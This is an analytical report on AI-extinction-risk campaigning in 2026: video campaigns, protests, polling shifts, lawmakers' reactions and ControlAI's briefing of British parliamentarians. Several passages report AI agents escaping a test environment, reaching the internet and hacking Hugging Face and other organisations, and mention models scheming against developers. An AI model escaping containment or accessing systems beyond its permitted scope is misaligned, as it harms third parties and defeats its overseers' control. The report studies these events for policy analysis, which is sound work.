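The data are unreliable too. One creator replied that his short videos should have scored 389 instead of 18, mainly because the estimate had missed about nine tenths of the time people spent watching them. He and Abramovitch also disagreed over whether to count weeks he had worked unpaid. Scores that can change twentyfold after one email aren't a good basis for choosing between channels, though the broad conclusion that videos are cheaper than adverts may still hold.

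*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that minutes watched are the wrong measure if the goal is to make people act. This is the more serious problem for anyone who wants a law. The three careers in AI safety are better evidence of an effect than millions of views, but they don't show that the videos win over the voters a treaty campaign needs.

Team Human, the largest video campaign so far, launched on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety. Spartz helped to found it. Its creators ask their audiences to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The sign-up form on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* requests a postal code so that organisers can send each signature to the signer's representative. The campaign advertises more than 300 million subscribers, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites*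 (2026) points out that this figure doesn't count separate people or signatures. The campaign says creators weren't paid to join, although the Center for AI Safety has sponsored some of their other videos. The campaign's effect will be hard to separate from the effects of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, because it began within weeks of both.

Campaigners could solve this problem by choosing at random where to advertise first. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Polls taken before and after the campaign, both in these states and in similar states it didn't target, would have given a rough idea of its effect. The institute doesn't appear to have published any such polls.

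### Protest and backlash

PauseAI's demonstrations are small, so their influence depends on who notices them. In June 2025 the group protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of releasing a model without the safety information it had promised. That August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter that PauseAI organised. This result is easier to trace than those of most campaigns, perhaps because the complaint concerned a specific promise. However, the parliamentarians might have signed without the protest, and they asked Google to keep its promise, which is much less than asking it to pause AI development.

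PauseAI has also joined a broader coalition with ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation, trade unions and religious groups, which all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 34 principles include labels for AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Many of these allies don't share the fear of extinction. The coalition gives the campaigners more political influence, but politicians could respond by requiring the labels and ignoring superintelligence.

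The warnings have also met opposition. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and industry-funded super PACs accuse the movement of holding back American progress. The industry has also hired influencers of its own. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a statement by the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, cites a WIRED investigation into undisclosed adverts on TikTok and Instagram. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thinks the money on both sides has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it. It is unclear how much of the hostility comes from talk of extinction, since the opponents had commercial reasons to fight regulation anyway.

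The most serious allegation is that such warnings encourage violence. After an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in the spring of 2026, industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that Substack posts about Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared under the suspect's name. If the suspect did write them, the posts would show that the suspect knew the argument, but not that the book led to the attack. The Existential Risk Observatory did not include violence among the possible harms it considered in 2021.

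## The incidents and insider warnings of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Seven weeks later, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic publicly resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Four days after that, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to slow down. These events brought more publicity than any campaign group could have bought. They also provide an unplanned test of what changes public opinion, but they happened so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

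### From the hack to the call for a slowdown

The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until 19 July, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Hugging Face had already announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, though it did not know whose system it was, according to *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* (Henrys). The agents had coordinated without human direction. OpenAI said the breach affected none of its customers' data, and in late August it called the incident a "warning shot".

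Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 records of its own cyber tests, and on 30 July it reported three similar cases, in less alarming circumstances. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access on. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they treated real computers as part of the exercise. Two of the three affected organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September.

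On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years training new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in seven posts on X. He accused both companies of racing to superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was more measured in interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes him telling CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction because they aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He expected the pressure to do so to grow, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary.

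Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that current models weren't an extinction threat, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to develop such a plan.

Dario Amodei's essay followed on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face hack had shown that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had chosen for them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company backed slower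 progress, as did Microsoft's Satya Nadella a day later. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and the company had already paused training of its newest model for a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

Amodei still thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for it. He believes the models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so nobody could have used the extra time well.

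### Small changes in the polls

Several pollsters happened to ask about AI before these events. Since March, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have tracked whether Americans think AI has a negative effect on society. The Existential Risk Observatory had already asked its open question about the causes of extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September, compares concern about that outcome with its level in 2023.

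| Americans who... | Earlier | Later | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | 24% (December 2025) | 34% (August 2026) | Months of AI progress, then the July disclosures |
| say AI has a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (20 September 2026) | Coxon, Hubinger, the fourth Anthropic case, Amodei's essay |
| are liberal, and worry that AI will end humanity | 42% of liberals (2023) | 61% (2026) | Three years of news |
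| are conservative, and worry that AI will end humanity | 45% of conservatives (2023) | 44% (2026) | Three years of news |

The second row comes closest to a before-and-after measurement of the September warnings, and it rose by only 3 points. The Straits Times gives a sample of 1,277 and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was similar, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. In the same poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If that news caused the whole rise and affected only the people who followed it, it shifted about one in 23 of them, on balance.

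Opinion could have shifted further, since only 11% of respondents thought AI was having a positive effect and half were unsure or gave no answer. But a question about AI's effect on society today is a poor way to detect fear of a future catastrophe. Someone could believe everything in Coxon's posts and still think that AI has done little harm so far. Opinions about policy were more one-sided, with 73% saying it was more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries and 55% favouring slowing down. Those two results come from a single wave, so they don't show whether the warnings increased support.

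The Existential Risk Observatory's awareness figure rose more, but before Coxon resigned. The Observatory hasn't published a survey taken after the resignation, so we can't tell from its data how much the resignation added to awareness. We also can't tell how much of the earlier rise came after 21 July, because the previous survey was eight months old.

In Britain, concern was already too common to rise much. In December 2025, 75% of people told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings. Support for regulation doesn't seem to have jumped. In a survey that King's College London published in May, two thirds wanted AI companies closely regulated even if that slowed development, according to ITPro's *British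 public deeply fearful of AI*. In September, the pollster Opinium found that 69% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. The two surveys asked different questions, but a large increase in support would probably have shown up anyway.

Almost a quarter of Britons, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, also told Opinium that they had cut back on AI or, less often, stopped using it because of the warnings (LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*). Opinium's question supplied the reason, and people are bad at judging why they changed a habit, or whether they did. Usage records would be better evidence. People can also cut back on using a chatbot without having any view on what the law should be.

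It is hard to say whether the September change lasted. AP-NORC's October poll still found most Americans uneasy about the pace of AI, but a single poll can't show a rise or a fall. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from late October, found that privacy and trust were prominent concerns and that half of Britons still used AI every week. So the warnings didn't produce a mass boycott, and ordinary complaints about AI hadn't gone away. A later wave of the Reuters/Ipsos question would be better evidence than either poll of whether the small rise held.

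### Five explanations that overlap

The Hugging Face hack was probably more persuasive than an argument could have been. Amodei named it as one of two reasons for changing course, and it was the story that had made catastrophe plausible to Engagious's focus groups. However, Alberto points out that people can see such incidents either as evidence that the technology is uncontrollable or as ordinary negligence across the industry. Someone who takes the second view may want better security without fearing extinction.

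Coxon's warning was unusually credible because he had so little to gain from it. Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four, while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public. That makes his warning hard to dismiss as advertising, a common suspicion about talk of extinction. But this sacrifice alone can't explain the attention his posts received. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) notes that by 13 September they had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI in 2024. Leike had been more senior than Coxon, and also accused his employer of neglecting safety. Coxon's posts may have drawn more attention because they followed a summer of hacks, because their language was much blunter, or because a senior colleague publicly confirmed his warning.

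Coxon's blunt sentence about extinction was the one that spread, even though extinction usually came last in the message rankings. However, X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so 169 million views may represent far fewer people. A shocking sentence can also spread among people who find it absurd.

In Politico's September poll, about 49% of French respondents thought that lab employees who warn of extinction sincerely believe it, while 25% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*. Among those aged 25 to 34, 34% thought they were marketing. Nobody had asked the same people before Coxon resigned. The size of Hubinger's estimate may have mattered less than who gave it, since the median American in the AI Impacts survey had started from a similar figure.

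The chief executives' support may have made a slowdown look reasonable to people who distrust activists, but polling doesn't show more support for a pause. In Politico's American poll, which began the day after Amodei's essay, support was no higher than in similar polls from 2023. This is only a rough test, because Amodei was asking for less than a pause. The executives' motives are also open to doubt. Mistral, a French AI company, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting the incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition.

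The hardest part to judge is how much credit campaigners deserve. Coxon's posts got more than 90 times as many views as the science video that ControlAI sponsored, at no cost to any campaign. The Observatory's awareness figure also rose faster in the months to August 2026 than in the year of the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. These comparisons suggest that events did more than campaigns to raise awareness. But campaigners were also far more active in 2026, with paid videos and millions of dollars of adverts. Awareness had also more than tripled by December 2025, before any of the incidents. And without years of earlier warnings, more people might have taken the hack for a routine data breach.

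Amodei gives campaigners less credit. The pause letter didn't persuade him in 2023, and in his essay he attributes his change of mind to better models and the hack. Campaigners were still quick to use Anthropic's warnings, which PauseAI activists repeated outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 21 September.

Dislike of technology companies in general is the least convincing explanation for a sudden change, since it was there all along. It can still help explain why so many people were ready to believe bad news about AI. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, from early October, reports that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 50% for Big Tech, 52% for arms manufacturers and 64% for social media companies. The gap with Big Tech means that general dislike of technology companies doesn't fully explain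 the figure for AI companies. Opinions varied much more with use of AI than with party: 34% of daily users were unfavourable, against 76% of people who don't use it. Using AI may make people like the companies, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

The polls can't show how much each of these explanations contributed to the change. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, the report of Anthropic's fourth incident and Amodei's essay all fell within five days, between two monthly waves of the Reuters/Ipsos tracker. Daily polling would have helped a little, but the causes also depended on each other. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, Amodei cited it, and journalists mentioned it in their stories about both. Without the attack, Coxon might still have resigned but drawn less attention, and Amodei might not have written the essay. An experiment could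 separate the effects of the messages by telling some people only about the attack, some only about the resignation and others about both, but it couldn't recreate a week in which the people around them were all talking about the same thing.

### How lawmakers reacted

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, immediately called for mandatory safety tests, but most of Congress was quieter. Seven weeks later, the day after Coxon resigned, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Altman about the hack. The incident seems to have given lawmakers something concrete to investigate, and the resignation seems to have made it urgent.

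Other members of both parties spoke up the same week. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, wrote that Washington needed to wake up. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted urgent safety talks with China. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." According to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, dozens of lawmakers were promoting new proposals. Some efforts had started earlier. In July, the Senate Republican leader had promised a bill on catastrophic risks, and Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had announced their plan to ban superintelligence the week before Coxon's posts (Common Dreams).

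Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology policy, said in the same article, "This is the first time most politicians have actually heard from a researcher." Silverman isn't a lawmaker, and Congress had already had the chance to hear from researchers when Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. But most members weren't in the room, so Silverman may be right about what they had personally heard. If so, three years of letters and testimony had reached fewer of them than campaigners might have hoped.

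Critics quickly dismissed the warnings. President Trump said on 10 September that he was not concerned about AI causing extinction and worried instead about losing to China, according to The Indian Express. Four days later he called the extinction risk a hoax. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, described the calls for regulation as "naked political activism". David Sacks and Cruz shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own.

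In the same week, Cruz therefore found the subject scary and distrusted the source of the warning. One critic, Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology, whose priority was a bill on college sports, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

European leaders were more receptive. Ursula von der Leyen backed a slowdown in her annual speech to the European Parliament, saying that if the people who develop the technology are clear about it, politicians should be too. Her reasoning is unusually direct evidence that insiders' warnings influenced a politician, or at least gave her an argument she wanted to use. In Britain the concern lasted into December, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham read MPs a letter from the government's AI Security Institute warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to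 control it. Asked about extinction that week, his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "I'm incredibly worried about it" (Head Topics' *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says He Is Worried AI Could Lead*). Narayan wanted to respond by building more of the technology in Britain, so that British values would shape it.

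## Briefing lawmakers one by one

Sam Silverman thought that most American politicians hadn't heard from an AI researcher before September 2026. By then, ControlAI had been briefing British lawmakers on extinction risk for two years. It asks each lawmaker to sign a statement, so it knows whom it warned and who then took a public position. Few campaigns aimed at the general public have records this good.

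### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez first looked for members with a known interest in AI, which was slow, then began contacting members with no known interest. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that more of them agreed to meet than expected. Members receive far more mail than they can read, so the team kept writing to those who hadn't replied. Nobody got angry, and some thanked the team for persisting.

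Briefings lasted about 45 minutes, and two people from ControlAI usually attended. The advisers asked the member to sign the statement, and often to suggest a colleague who might be interested. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly, question ministers and propose legislation, and advised them on how to do so.

ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". It then calls on the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

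A signatory therefore accepts that superintelligence is a security threat and that the most powerful AI needs binding rules. The statement doesn't mention a pause, a treaty or a ban. Members can also sign it without believing that extinction is likely, because the sentence about extinction only reports what others have said. The policy was fairly safe for Labour members, since their party had promised AI legislation.

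ControlAI wants a ban, and García Martínez describes the statement as a first step towards discussing one. Some signatories may have a different goal. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, leads the campaign in the House of Lords, where she now sits, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). She defines success as formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat, with guardrails, alongside heavy investment in British AI.

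### What members knew, and what persuaded them

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 UK lawmakers. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80% to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none, so hardly anyone in these offices had time to read about AI. Several lawmakers said technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and they were glad to hear about the risks.

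If an adviser only asserted that AI could cause extinction, the member would probably ask how, and the adviser had little authority to answer. García Martínez found it more effective to show members the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories. The advisers explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, and pointed out that the heads of the companies building the technology had also signed. They could then explain what worried the signatories, starting with the fact that developers train AI systems on data and don't fully understand how the resulting systems work.

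The argument from expert opinion did worst in AI Impacts' survey of the public, but that version included a low estimate of the risk, while the 2023 statement gives no number. Famous names are also more useful to a politician than to a survey respondent, because they make it safer to repeat an alarming claim in public. García Martínez didn't test the two approaches against each other, though, so the advice is based on experience.

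The advisers also used polls to show members that voters would approve. In a YouGov survey for ControlAI, 79% of Britons supported an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Members often asked to keep the press articles that García Martínez brought. Neither the polls nor the articles show that voters care much about the issue, which ranks low among public concerns.

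Another argument compared AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, drug companies must test a medicine in several phases, and regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Members usually understood the point, though the conversation could drift from AI to bridges. The comparison supports licensing more directly than a ban, because regulators do approve bridges. ControlAI would reply that nobody knows how to show that a superintelligence is safe, whereas engineers know how to calculate the load on a bridge.

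Some members suspected that company heads were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez also met these objections:

| Objection | ControlAI's answer |
|---|---|
| AI isn't impressive (one staff member said ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones) | Show experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers |
| Governments can't even keep videos of suicides off the internet | Nobody can uninvent a technology, so act before its release |
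| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Ask whether boards always prevent harm |
| An AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme | It only has to work out that its developers' plan doesn't serve its goals best |

The answer about the internet is the weakest because it explains why governments should act early, but not why a member who doubts they can control technology should expect them to succeed. Another member interrupted a briefing to ask what to do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." For this reason, García Martínez recommends mentioning practical next steps early in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Research on fear appeals supports the advice, since warnings work better when people believe the remedy will work. Practical steps are also easier to suggest to lawmakers than to voters, because lawmakers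 can question a minister or propose an amendment themselves.

One in three of the members ControlAI had met by May 2025 signed the statement, although the MPs and staff who saw it before the campaign began had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". A milder statement might have won more support.

A member's background affected meetings more than party did, although García Martínez had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour members to feel quite different. Members who had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry asked different questions. The team kept about 80% of the pitch the same between meetings and experimented with the rest. They often tried new arguments on staff first because staff were more candid than members.

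### The arithmetic of 125 signatures

By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed the statement. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The figures come from ControlAI and appear in lgonza and a co-author's comparison of the group with other campaigns. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and employed 9 to 15 people, about three of whom worked full time on the British parliaments.

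125 signatories ÷ 16 months × 12 ≈ 94 a year

94 a year ÷ 3 staff ≈ 31 per staff member a year

The 16 months run from December 2024, but ControlAI dates its systematic briefings from November, and García Martínez writes that the first ones took place in September. Counting from September gives 20 months and a rate of 75 signatories a year, or 25 per staff member. That is a fifth lower than the rate over 16 months, but still impressive for three people.

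About 48.5% of the members who hadn't backed the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. Across 160 meetings, that would be roughly 78 signatures, leaving 47 people who presumably signed by email or before their meeting. So the briefings probably produced about two thirds of the signatures.

The success rate also seems to have risen. If the first 70 meetings led to about 23 signatures, or about a third, the next 90 led to about 55, or roughly 60%, though some members may have signed months after an early briefing. García Martínez found the first ten signatories the hardest to win. Growth was steady up to 40 or 50, after which signatories began introducing colleagues and members felt safer joining people they trusted. This account is plausible, but AI was also in the news more, and García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI progress helped.

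The published total has hardly changed since May. Ahmed gave it as more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still put it at over 125 in August. At the earlier rate, it would have reached about 150 by then. The website may be out of date, or the advisers may have moved on to asking for a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers sent the prime minister a letter in September urging support for a bill to ban superintelligence. The letter goes well beyond the statement and is better evidence that some members accept ControlAI's actual goal.

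### What signatories did next

Adding a name takes a member very little time, so later actions are better evidence of conviction. In December 2025, MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition, and asked about extinction in committee meetings. The government held that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*.

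The House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. Peers repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider a prohibition. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a signatory, then argued for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Another signatory, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control (Browne (2026)). By May, lgonza and the co-author had counted 20 public statements about extinction from superintelligence that followed from the briefings. Even if each came from a different member, that is only about one for every six signatories.

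The most concrete result was NC12, an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, a signatory, drafted it with ControlAI's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026 with a group of Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) MPs. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously weaken national security or cause severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

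NC12 is much narrower than a ban. Under it, a British minister could switch off data centres in Britain but not in Texas, and by the time an emergency is obvious it may be too late to switch anything off. In early May the Commons had not considered the amendment. The government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

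### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has since used the method abroad. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and by August 2026 more than 30 lawmakers had backed the campaign. That is close to the one-in-three rate of the first British meetings, though the rate would be lower if the employee had met many more lawmakers by then. The Canadian parliament also held several hearings on AI risk, where ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), testified, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The Canadian results are good evidence that the method doesn't depend on García Martínez or on something peculiar to Westminster.

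Progress in the United States has been slower. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. It doesn't report any American signatories, although Miotti says the group has shared a draft ban with offices of both parties. One difficulty may be getting access to lawmakers. In Britain, 126 of García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings were with members themselves, but campaigners in Washington mostly see staff. An earlier campaigner likewise had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023 (Orpheus and hath, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*).

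ControlAI leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give the group a concrete chance of achieving an international ban within a few years. More money would pay for more briefings, but no briefing has yet led to a law, so there is no basis for calculating how many it would take to get a treaty between rival powers.

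### Eight other campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Two aren't directly comparable, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from local councillors and Greenpeace collected them from voters. The table shows the other six, with rates calculated from the comparison's figures for signatures, duration and staff.

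| Campaign | What members supported | Members | Per year | Per parliamentary staff member, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 | 94 | 31 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | The Climate and Nature Bill | 246 | 45 | 22–45 |
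| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Letters against net zero policies | about 50 | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Broad environmental principles | 130 at its peak | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Groups on international development | 375 | 9 | 1–2 |

These figures support the comparison's conclusion that ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns. But they don't establish its claim that ControlAI won more signatures per staff member than Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a climate bill. Zero Hour has one or two parliamentary staff, so its rate could be lower or higher than ControlAI's.

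ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour almost disappears if one counts only MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, and Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, so both gained about 35 a year. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask both recruited MPs more than twice as fast. MPs matter most to a government that wants to keep its majority, although peers can amend bills and members of the devolved legislatures can raise the subject there.

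The rates also cover different periods. ControlAI's covers its first 16 months, when a campaign can sign up the most willing members, while Results UK's is an average over 40 years. This favors ControlAI, but the authors chose to compare it with well-known and relatively successful campaigns, which works against it. A random sample would probably include many that achieved almost nothing.

Signatures also differ in how much commitment they involve. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion, a formal way for MPs to register an opinion that rarely has consequences for them. Supporting Zero Hour means backing a particular bill. The comparison rates ControlAI's request as high in commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. That rating seems generous because ControlAI's statement leaves the content of the regulation open, though a politician may have risked some ridicule in 2025 by signing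 a statement that used the word "extinction".

The authors also argue that ControlAI had none of the six advantages they looked for, such as insider founders, celebrity supporters or existing public sentiment. Few people were thinking about superintelligence, but ControlAI could show members a list of Nobel laureates and company heads, a governing party's promise to regulate, and a poll in which 87% wanted proof of safety, any of which most new campaigns would welcome.

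Both authors belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI commented on their draft, and the authors recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. They disclose all of this. They also publish enough of their figures for readers to recalculate the results, so the conflict of interest matters less for the numbers than for judgements such as the commitment ratings.

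### Who accepts a meeting

The success rate of nearly one in two applies only to members who agreed to a meeting. According to lgonza and the co-author, ControlAI's signatories make up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. 160 meetings would cover at most about 11% of that total. Members who give 45 minutes to a group called ControlAI are likely to be more curious or worried about AI than the rest, and some would have supported regulation anyway. Briefing the rest would probably produce a lower rate.

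The authors admit that they don't know how many signatories would have reached the same view without a briefing. They still think ControlAI was the main cause, because lawmakers in other countries hadn't spoken out about extinction in such numbers. But Britain was also unusual in having hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the first government institute for AI safety. The signatures in Canada, where ControlAI arrived later, make their conclusion more convincing.

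ControlAI could test whether its briefings influence lawmakers with fairly little extra work. It already contacts lawmakers in large numbers, so it could choose at random whom to approach this year and whom to approach next year, then compare what the two groups say in Parliament and how they vote. Members who refuse a meeting would have to be counted in the group approached first, because those who accept may already be more sympathetic.

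### Ten thousand emails

ControlAI also provides a tool that helps people write to their representatives. By May 2026, its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. lgonza and the co-author attribute about 5 to 10 signatures to these emails, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent, compared with one for roughly every two meetings.

An email takes ControlAI almost no work, though, while a meeting takes two advisers and weeks of messages to arrange. Emails may also make briefings more successful. García Martínez thinks they made the problem more salient to MPs, and ControlAI tells its supporters that lawmakers joined partly because of thousands of messages from the public. If an MP agrees to a briefing after 20 constituents have written, and then signs, the signature is credited to the briefing alone.

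Many emails still achieve nothing visible. In the comments on *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, a reader complained that an MP's office sent only automated replies or careful letters that promised nothing. Asking for a meeting may work better. *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* describes how PauseAI UK helped three constituents in Oxford meet their MP. They expected ten minutes and got 45, which is what ControlAI's professionals usually get. One meeting with a friendly MP is weak evidence, but MPs have more reason to meet their own voters than to meet a campaign group, and volunteers could hold such meetings in every constituency.

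### Evidence from outside the campaign

No published experiment appears to have tested how lawmakers respond to a warning of extinction. The closest is *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a conjoint experiment on other subjects that examined what kinds of evidence lead policymakers to recommend a programme. They cared most about the size of the programme's effect, whether it suited their political context and whether it was feasible. Research quality, such as method or sample size, made little difference. If this carries over to AI, ControlAI may gain more by showing that a ban is workable than by improving its evidence of the danger. However, a programme with measured results is very different from a ban on something that doesn't exist yet.

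Some lawmakers worry about AI without having been persuaded by ControlAI. At a congressional round table in April 2026, five months before Coxon resigned, the Arizona Republican Eli Crane asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes anxiety in both parties, much of it about Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. But members also worried about deepfakes, energy use and sensitive government data, and one asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

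A lawmaker's signature on a warning about AI extinction does not guarantee lasting support for regulation. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in May 2023, apparently the only sitting legislator in the world to do so, and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of a House task force on AI, Lieu was no longer convinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. Lieu told POLITICO, in an article quoted in *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, that being scared wasn't enough because a law has to address a specific danger. After months of talks with IBM and its allies, the task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, said more lawmakers were openly questioning the danger.

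The Hugging Face attack has since given lawmakers a more specific harm to point to, but they still disagree about how to respond. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports splits within both parties in September 2026. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would make the US lose the race with China, which put him at odds with Luna's call for a special session. Some Democrats wanted only tougher safety reviews, not the ban Sanders proposed.

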